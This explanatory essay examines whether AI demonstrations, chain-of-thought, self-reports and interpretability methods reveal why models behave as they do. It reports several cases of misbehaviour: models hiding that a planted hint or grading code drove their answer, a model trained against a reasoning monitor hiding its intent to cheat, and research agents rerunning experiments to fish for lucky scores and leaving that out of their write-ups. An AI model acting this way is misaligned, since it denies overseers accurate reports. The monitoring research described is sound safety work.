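Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that demonstrations of AI systems behaving badly will persuade well-informed optimists. A system's behaviour follows from its code and training, so an expert who examines the set-up afterwards can always explain why the system did what it did. The expert then finds the behaviour unsurprising and sees no reason to worry more than before, because they think it was equally probable whether or not advanced AI is dangerous (a likelihood ratio of one). Byrnes adds that, in hindsight, the behaviour will seem obvious even to people who could not have predicted it.

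Sceptics are sometimes right to discount a demonstration. If researchers instruct a model to pursue a goal at all costs and it does so, they have mostly shown that it follows instructions. To reduce hindsight bias, researchers could ask sceptics to write down beforehand what they expect the model to do. Those who predict the bad behaviour could reasonably keep their opinion, while the others would have to admit that it surprised them.

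Byrnes also argues that people are optimistic for different reasons. Some believe that no company would be foolish enough to run a dangerous system, or that a government would step in. They may accept everything a demonstration shows about the software and still be optimistic, because their confidence is in people and institutions. It is hard to think of a demonstration that would change their minds, short of a real disaster.

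Byrnes accepts that demonstrations do persuade people who doubt the capability itself. A one-minute recording can refute the belief that a computer could never imitate a colleague's voice. This may be why Lowenthal called CivAI's presentation a wake-up call. The demonstrations for lawmakers mostly showed what people could do with AI tools, so they offered little to a legislator who already knew that and trusted the police or the companies to cope.

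### Release as a demonstration

The demonstration with the clearest effect on legislators may have been an ordinary product launch. According to Pluribus News, the debut of ChatGPT in late 2022 galvanised policymakers in the American states, and it also prompted Hansen and Hiregowdara to found CivAI. OpenAI has long used a similar argument to justify releasing its models. It says that if the public can use each new system, people and institutions will see for themselves what AI does and have time to adapt. (A company that sells subscriptions has other reasons to release them too.)

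The argument is right about selection, because users choose their own tasks, see the failures as well as the successes, and know roughly how many times they had to ask. An accountant who has used a chatbot for a month knows more about its reliability in accounting than any video could show, though little about its abilities in chemistry.

However, users get a restricted version of the model. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and when it passes a security request to an older model, the user doesn't see how well the newer one would have done. Axios reports that OpenAI also chose a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber. There are sensible reasons for these limits, but they apply to the abilities that matter most for public safety, so ordinary use is least informative about the dangers that most concern legislators.

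Companies also have stronger models that they have not released in any form. Internal models produced the unit-distance result in May and the hundreds of proofs in October. It's not clear how far ahead of the public models they were. A user quoted by thezvi says agents built on public models had already solved some of the October problems.

In late 2026 the public had to judge an AI capability without being able to try the model or check its results. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical papers on cryptography that had no practical effect on existing systems. Two days later, American government agencies and a group of large companies urged everyone to move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. thezvi explains in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that these warnings arose from separate findings by OpenAI and Anthropic that remain secret. On 3 December Google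 and Mozilla announced that they would stop relying on P-256, a widely used standard. Replacing it takes money and effort, so their decision gives outsiders better evidence than the warnings alone that the findings are serious.

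## A model's own account of its reasoning

People who can try a model can ask it to explain its answers, and they may treat the explanation as a record of how the model reached them. Researchers do this too. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

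A language model produces three kinds of text that can look like an explanation of its reasoning: the chain of thought it writes before it answers, the reason it gives if the user asks afterwards, and claims about its inner state, such as that it feels unsure. It generates all three the same way. The network computes a probability for every possible next word, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

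The chain of thought can affect the answer, because every word in it becomes input for the words that follow. But the network performs billions of multiplications to produce each word, so the text leaves out nearly all of the computation, possibly including the part that mattered. When a user asks for a reason afterwards, the model generates text that fits as an explanation of the answer already in the conversation. The network can still draw on some intermediate results from when it wrote the answer, but the explanation need not match them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that the training text is full of people describing their own minds, so a model can make similar claims about its inner states whether or not it can detect anything about itself.

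### The hint experiment

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what in fact produced the behaviour. Researchers seldom know what that was, so they plant a cause themselves:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
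3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to A.
4. They count how often the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

Since the hint is the only change, it probably caused most of the switches, and researchers can correct for the few that would have happened anyway. A chain of thought that argues for A on its merits and never mentions the professor has left out a cause of the answer. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an early version of this method, from a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. They tested whether a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, and found that it also affects the answer in other ways.

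Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, did so in 39%. If Claude never mentions a hint it has not used, then it fails to mention the hint in 100% of the cases where the hint had no influence and in 75% of the cases where the hint changed its answer. The omission is only 1.33 times as probable when the hint had no influence, so it is almost no evidence that Claude ignored the hint.

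Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models, most of them newer, with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted runs (about 29%). The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in those cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, the models acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time.

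These rates depend heavily on the judge that classifies the responses. When other researchers repeated Anthropic's test on DeepSeek R1, a recent Claude model rated R1's chains of thought far more faithful than Anthropic had reported, while an older Claude model rated the same transcripts close to Anthropic's figure. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The difficult cases are those in which a chain of thought mentions the hint without clearly relying on it. A 10-point difference in faithfulness between two models therefore means little unless the same judge assessed both.

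A user who sees only the final reply learns even less. Using a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

One of DeepSeek R1's answers looks more like suppression. The question was what a doctor should do when a competent patient refuses insulin, and the prompt included grading code that marked option B (asking a court to appoint a guardian) as correct. In its chain of thought, R1 repeatedly concluded that the doctor should respect the refusal (option C), while noting that the code favored B. Its reply recommended B and gave several legal and ethical arguments for it, without mentioning the code.

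The evidence is patchier for newer commercial models. Recent Claude models, including Fable 5, still use the hints, although Anthropic has said in its system cards that they hardly do and that the test therefore no longer works on them. They use hints less often than older models do, and mostly when the hint is right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints fairly often and rarely mention them. But these companies now show outsiders only a summary of the chain of thought, so they cannot tell whether the model or the summary left the hint out.

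Models also tend to mention misleading hints more often than helpful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be partly because a model given a correct hint can often find good reasons for the answer and may no longer need the hint. Even so, a model's explanation of a correct answer is not necessarily more complete than its explanation of a wrong one.

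The experiment leaves out the cases where the answer does not change. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models keep their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76% of cases, and many often fail to mention the cue then too. Two other findings are more encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts with no planted hint, but at fairly low rates.

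### Reasons given afterwards

The best-known example of a false explanation comes from a model adding 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, added the numbers. One set of steps estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

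The answer was right, and the explanation was a valid way to reach it. The model had learned to add from one part of its training and to explain addition from another, which contained what people write about it. Many people also do mental arithmetic by rough estimate and might give the schoolbook method if asked. The difference between method and explanation hardly matters for a sum, because anyone can check the answer. It matters more when a user relies on the explanation to decide whether to believe the answer.

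The reasons a model gives afterwards can still depend on what happened inside it. In one of Lindsey's experiments on Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, the researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply. When they asked about it, the model called the word an accident. They then repeated the test, but first added the concept of bread to the model's activations, the numbers that the network's units pass to one another. This time the model accepted the word as intended, so its answer did not depend on the text alone. The experiment also shows that such an account can be wrong, since the researchers had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

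### Claims about inner states

Lindsey used the same technique to test whether models can report their own states. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about dust and subtracted the average for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that it might have a thought planted in it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before the word appeared in its reply, and then named the word correctly.

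At the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing planted, so by the rule of three its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be up to about 3%. The planted patterns did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes does not explain the result. In one of the odd failures, with "ocean" planted, the model denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

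The results depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning planted thoughts, it answered yes in 20% of trials with nothing planted and 42% of trials with a concept planted. Only two of the 50 replies with a concept planted suggested that the model had noticed the concept. A user who asks a chatbot that question will therefore get many false alarms and learn very little from the answers.

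Other researchers have found the same ability in open models and can raise or lower it considerably. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B before and after its training as an assistant, and again after weakening its tendency to refuse requests. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

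| Model and condition | Noticed a planted concept | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best settings | About 20% (and named it) | 0 in 100 trials | Lindsey |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal weakened | 63.8% | 7.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | About 40% | 42.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
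| Qwen 32B | 0.3% | Not given | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
| Qwen 32B, after the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |

The untrained Gemma claimed to notice a planted thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its claims gave no information about whether a thought had been planted. The rise after researchers weakened the model's tendency to refuse suggests that companies' training had taught it to deny having inner states, in which case its denials are poor evidence too.

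Models detect a planted concept more easily than they identify it. Even with refusal weakened, Gemma both detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Lederman and Mahowald, reports that Qwen and Llama models often detected a planted concept but named the wrong one, and that "apple" was a common guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect when a concept has been planted but questions whether this is self-knowledge, because the network may simply be picking up and reporting an irregularity in its input and activations.

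That dispute matters less to a user than how little of the model's report anyone has checked. Opus 4.1 often described what the planted thought felt like, and Lindsey warns that it may have made up those details. The experiments are evidence that the model can sometimes detect a strong, artificial disturbance, but they give no reason to believe a model that says a customer's accent did not influence it.

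### Tasks that need written working

The hint experiment probably makes the chain of thought look less useful than it is for harder tasks. A model can take a professor's opinion into account without writing anything down. But if a task has too many steps for the network to complete in a single run, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. The chain of thought is then part of the computation, and the model would fail if it left steps out.

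METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model. METR chose maths problems the model had failed in all ten attempts and gave it a clue to each answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues took work to decipher. In one, the answer, 4,056, was the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002.

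In 21,272 runs with clues too hard for the models to use without written working, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's. A chain of thought that did the clue's arithmetic correctly would pass even if it said the numbers came from a dream. When METR counted a chain of thought as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

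For monitoring, the looser standard may be enough. METR gave OpenAI's o3 model each problem and chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. The monitor caught 99.3% of clue use and raised false alarms on 3.8% of runs without it. It was about 137 times as likely to pass a run that used no clue as one that did (96.2% against 0.7%), so a pass is far stronger evidence that no clue was used than the absence of a mention in Anthropic's test. Alarms are less reliable when clue use is rare. If one run in 1,000 involved a clue, about 38 of every 39 alarms would be false, so someone would still have to check them.

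METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them. Using a clue is also only a stand-in for the reasoning that worries safety researchers, such as planning sabotage. Working with METR, experts at the security startup Gray Swan spent 119 hours trying to write prompts that would lower faithfulness or fool the monitor, and the results held up against modest efforts of this kind. But the models date from 2025, and a more capable model may be able to do the same tasks without writing out its reasoning.

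Developers can also destroy the chain of thought's value as evidence by training on it. As an invented example, suppose a coding model writes down its plan in nine out of ten cases where it cheats. A chain of thought with no such plan is then ten times as likely when the model is honest as when it cheats. If the developer now penalises every chain of thought that mentions cheating, runs in which the model cheats silently keep their full reward, so training favours silent cheating. If the model ends up writing down its plan in only one case in 20, the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.05. The chains of thought look much better, but a monitor that reads them is almost useless for detecting cheating. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that after enough training against a monitor of its reasoning, a model kept cheating but hid its intent.

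Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward does not fully protect its accuracy. Young also cites a study in which Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The hints were easy, so the models did not need to write about them.

### Models' reports on their own work

AI agents increasingly write up work that took them hours or days, and a busy reader may see only the write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training method. The target was to match the improvement from a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of that improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable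 5's method did not improve performance.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models kept repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances of a lucky score. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described in detail methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

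The newer GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method, based its own method on a partial copy of the human one. It searched the code for the human method's abbreviation but did not mention that method in its write-up. Owen and Bye leave open how much Sol and Fable 5 were cheating and how much they were confused. Owen and Bye also point out that the write-ups were misleading mainly in what they omitted. Epoch's staff could correct the write-ups because they had the transcripts and experimental records, which customers and journalists usually don't have.

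Agents can also hedge so much that their reports become uninformative. In July 2026 researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected both resulting manuscripts. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by members of the team, the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings rather than changing course. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* quotes one reviewer who called the prose "dense and heavily hedged" and found that it often obscured what the agent had done. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, but an author who has worked on the same question for months is also well placed to spot confusion.

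### Using a model's explanation

A model's explanation is most useful as a hypothesis to test. If a bank's software rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's income as the reason, the bank can rerun the application with only the income raised. If the software now approves the loan, income mattered. The bank can then change only the postcode in the original application. If that also reverses the decision, the explanation was incomplete. Researchers with access to the model can also look for causes in its activations.

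An explanation can also be evidence of what a model intends, especially when the model writes down a plan and then carries it out. Fable 5's remark about fishing for checkpoints is good evidence of why it repeated its runs, because the remark fits what the model did and training is unlikely to have rewarded such an admission. A model's claim to have good intentions is weaker evidence, since training rewards models for sounding helpful and honest.

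No explanation can establish that the reasons it gives were the only ones. The bank can rule out particular causes by testing them one at a time, but it can only test the ones somebody thinks of. If it has tested income and postcode, it still doesn't know whether the applicant's surname made a difference.

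## Explanations drawn from inside the network

Interpretability researchers study the computation that produces a model's text, including the text in which it explains itself. With access to a model's weights, they can record every number inside it as it runs, change any of those numbers and run it again. This is far more complete access than neuroscientists have to a living brain, but the researchers still have to work out what the numbers mean.

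In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that they found the model was already considering words that rhyme with "grab it" at the break between the two lines, and that it wrote the second line to end with "rabbit". They had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Researchers can support a claim like this with a probe, a feature, a circuit or an intervention, each of which establishes something different.

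### Four ways to examine a rhyme

A probe is a simple formula that extracts one piece of information from a network's activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest kind, which is built from averages. For the couplet, a researcher could average the activations at many line breaks before lines ending in "rabbit", then subtract the average at many other line breaks.

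Suppose the network has only three units, and their average activations are (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) before "rabbit" and (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) elsewhere. The difference is (0.8, 0, 0.2). The probe multiplies new activations by these three numbers and adds up the results, so activations of (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) score 0.66 and activations of (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) score 0.18. The threshold is 0.46, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so the probe predicts "rabbit" only in the first case.

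An accurate probe establishes that the information is present, but the information may not be a plan. If most of the "rabbit" couplets have a first line ending in "grab it", the probe can succeed by detecting those words, which the model has just read. To rule this out, the researcher would need couplets with the same first line and different endings, such as "rabbit" and "habit". Even then, the model might never use the information. Probes have been popular for about a decade, but in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field from November, Barez, Wu and colleagues still think researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

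A probe can detect only the properties researchers choose to test for. To find others, researchers split the activations into features. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as any interpretable property encoded by neurons, the network's simple units, or formally as a direction in the space of activations, like (0.8, 0, 0.2) above. A feature may involve several neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". If every pair could represent a concept, 100 neurons could represent 4,950 concepts.

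The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. It rewrites each set of activations x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where nearly all of the strengths f are zero. Its training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the use of too many directions at once. Researchers then read the passages in which a direction is most active and give it a name.

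A direction's name is only a guess from examples. A direction named "rabbit" might be active at the line break because the model is planning a rhyme, or because the first line mentions a carrot. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a feature researchers had named "God" might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection to God, and that different teams mapping the same model got different results. A useful control is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. If the features look just as tidy there, their tidiness isn't evidence that the real network learned them.

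A circuit is a set of features and the weights that link them, ideally the smallest part of the network that performs a particular task. For example, the two sets of steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 form a circuit. A circuit for the couplet would run from the sound of "grab it", through a rabbit feature at the line break, to the last word of the second line. Tracing a circuit identifies a path by which one part could affect another. Researchers often trace circuits in a simplified replacement for the model, so they still have to check that the original works the same way.

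Researchers test an explanation by intervening, which means changing one part of the network while it runs. To test whether a "rabbit" feature helped produce the rhyme in a couplet, they would turn the feature down at the line break and have the model write the second line again. If the new line ends in "habit", the feature influenced the rhyme. If it still ends in "rabbit", either the feature did not matter or something else compensated for its loss.

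Researchers can also boost a feature. TIME reports that when Anthropic boosted one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant, until the researchers reversed the boost. This establishes that the feature can make Claude mention the bridge, but not that it is the reason Claude does so when a tourist is planning a trip to San Francisco. A strong boost may push a network into states it never reaches in ordinary use. A part of a network may also affect more than one behavior, like the neurons in QwQ-32B that affected both its statements about being tested and its refusals.

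| Method | Possible finding for the couplet | What the finding supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A formula predicts "rabbit" from activations at the line break | The information is present |
| Feature | A direction named "rabbit" is active there | This part of the activity goes with the concept |
| Circuit | A path connects that direction to the last word | One part could affect the other |
| Intervention | Turning the direction down changes the last word | The part affects the behaviour in the cases tried |

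### One behaviour, thousands of explanations

Even if an explanation passes every causal test, other explanations may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search almost completely. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, including "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which method the network had learned, and where in the network it was computed.

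The researchers first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 remnants that still computed XOR perfectly. For each remnant, they listed every interpretation of its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per remnant, or 45,543 in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate methods for computing XOR and searching the network for groups of units that could be carrying out the steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing a step in the method always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding units in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. So they could not tell which method the network used from interventions, the most demanding of the four kinds of evidence.

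The problem grew with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second.

These counts exaggerate the confusion somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same method in two places as two conflicting explanations. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to match. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline stopped being significant after four functions, and a language model has to perform far more than four tasks. But a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last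 few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different and ask anyone who thinks so to show why.

If two explanations predict the same behaviour and suggest the same repair, an engineer can use either. But a company that reports finding *the* reason for a model's behaviour implies that it looked for other reasons and ruled them out. Usually the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the company has found a mechanism sufficient to produce the behaviour.

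### Scores for each input

The explanations that businesses use most are much simpler than circuits. An attribution method scores each of a model's inputs by how much it contributed to the output. For a loan application, income might score +20 and existing debt −15. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have been used in cancer diagnosis, intensive care and the design of clinical trials.

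Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such scores can be worthless for some of the questions people ask of them. The theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which sound desirable:

- The method is complete. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a comparison group.
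- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's score depends only on its own contribution.

It also requires one condition on the data and one on the model. The input must be able to vary continuously around the case in question, and the comparison group must include values further away. The family of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

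To see why the scores fail, suppose two banks use models that give an applicant 60 points for an income of $50,000, while the average applicant gets 40 points for income. Both models add up separate contributions, so the applicant's score for income is 60 − 40, or +20, at each bank. At the first bank, points keep rising with income. At the second, they peak at $45,000 and then fall, which would be a strange rule for a person to write, but one a neural network could learn. A higher salary would help the applicant only at the first bank, yet both banks report the same +20.

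The theorem makes this general. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores whether a model behaves in a certain way near a given case. Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, both measured on the least favourable model. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

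A coin toss has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.5, which add up to 1. If a rule is guaranteed to catch the behaviour 90% of the time, its guaranteed specificity is at most 10%, so on some models it may raise false alarms in 90% of the cases where the behaviour is absent. Its guaranteed likelihood ratio is therefore at most one.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores could still work well on models trained in practice. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on both questions. Some simpler methods did better on tables of data, but none did on images.

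Researchers in one study of clinical trials took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. This inference is not valid in general, because an input can have a score of zero and still have a large effect. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a further impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

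Bilodeau and colleagues suggest rerunning the model with the input changed, as a bank can do with an applicant's income. This takes more computing than producing one set of scores but gives a reliable answer. The scores still correctly describe how the model's output for one case differs from its average output. For a model that only adds up fixed multiples of its inputs, they also answer the applicant's question.

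### The dispute over neurons

Researchers turned to features because they had given up on interpreting single neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for humans to understand, since many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts that seldom occur together.

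In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish it by co-authoring the work that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Cammarata, many other neurons that look muddled have expanded from one idea to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

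Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the other 2 to 4%. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a better comparison, reporting that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. Because the model is the same, the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both.

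Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too generous. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look mixed to him. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how many of a neuron's weak responses to include. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata does not think the exact number matters much.

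With enough imagination, a person can link almost any two things, so a description that fits examples the researcher has already seen is weak evidence unless it also predicts new ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time. The comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than passages that almost fit the description. The researchers also used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. That is a harder test, which a vague description would probably have failed. Cammarata and the other researchers on that paper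 all work at Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February and which stands to benefit if networks are readable.

Support has also come from outside the company. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and used this to trace circuits directly through neurons. In November, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

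Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Anyone who looked only at the texts that activate it would think it mixed religion with hacking. The example also shows that their claim differs from Cammarata's. It is about what a neuron does on one occasion, so a neuron that did unrelated jobs on different occasions would still pass their test.

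Both views may be partly right. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects little mixing in the neurons but a good deal in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results for later layers to read. Linsefors argues that mixing everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. If so, researchers could interpret the neurons more easily than the information passed between layers.

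If Cammarata is right, explanations become easier to make and check. A sparse autoencoder is an extra model with its own errors, and two teams that each train one may get different lists of features. Neurons are parts of the original network, so if a researcher reports that neuron 2,760 in layer 28 adds "John", anyone with the weights can test that claim on the same neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons already help auditors find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

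Readable neurons would not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. In the first of their two searches, each neuron had a clear reading as a logic gate, but there were still tens of thousands of incompatible accounts of how the network computed XOR. Nanda makes a related point in the Hindustan Times article with a deliberately silly example. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might turn out to be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Somebody who knows what every neuron responds to would still have to work out what the neurons do in combination.

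### The part nobody has explained

Tigges and colleagues measured how much their descriptions of neurons leave out. They switched a neuron off, which made the model worse at predicting text, and then replaced the neuron's activity with what another model predicted from the description alone. This reversed 73% of the damage that could be undone. The description therefore missed more than a quarter of the neuron's contribution, even though the test covered only its strong responses, which are the easiest to describe.

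Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step raised one language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues call the effect modest.

But an explanation that accounts for 97% of a model's average performance on ordinary text might account for none of what it does once in a million conversations, because behaviour that rare has almost no effect on the average. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of the field, as saying that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

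Networks often have several routes to the same result. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Even if a researcher finds a real route by which a model recalls that Paris is in France, blocking it may not change the model's answer.

Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous material, a process called unlearning, and then test it with questions it could answer before. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Failing the test would therefore be poor evidence that such a model cannot help an attacker, because hiding knowledge is closer to adding a safeguard, which may or may not hold.

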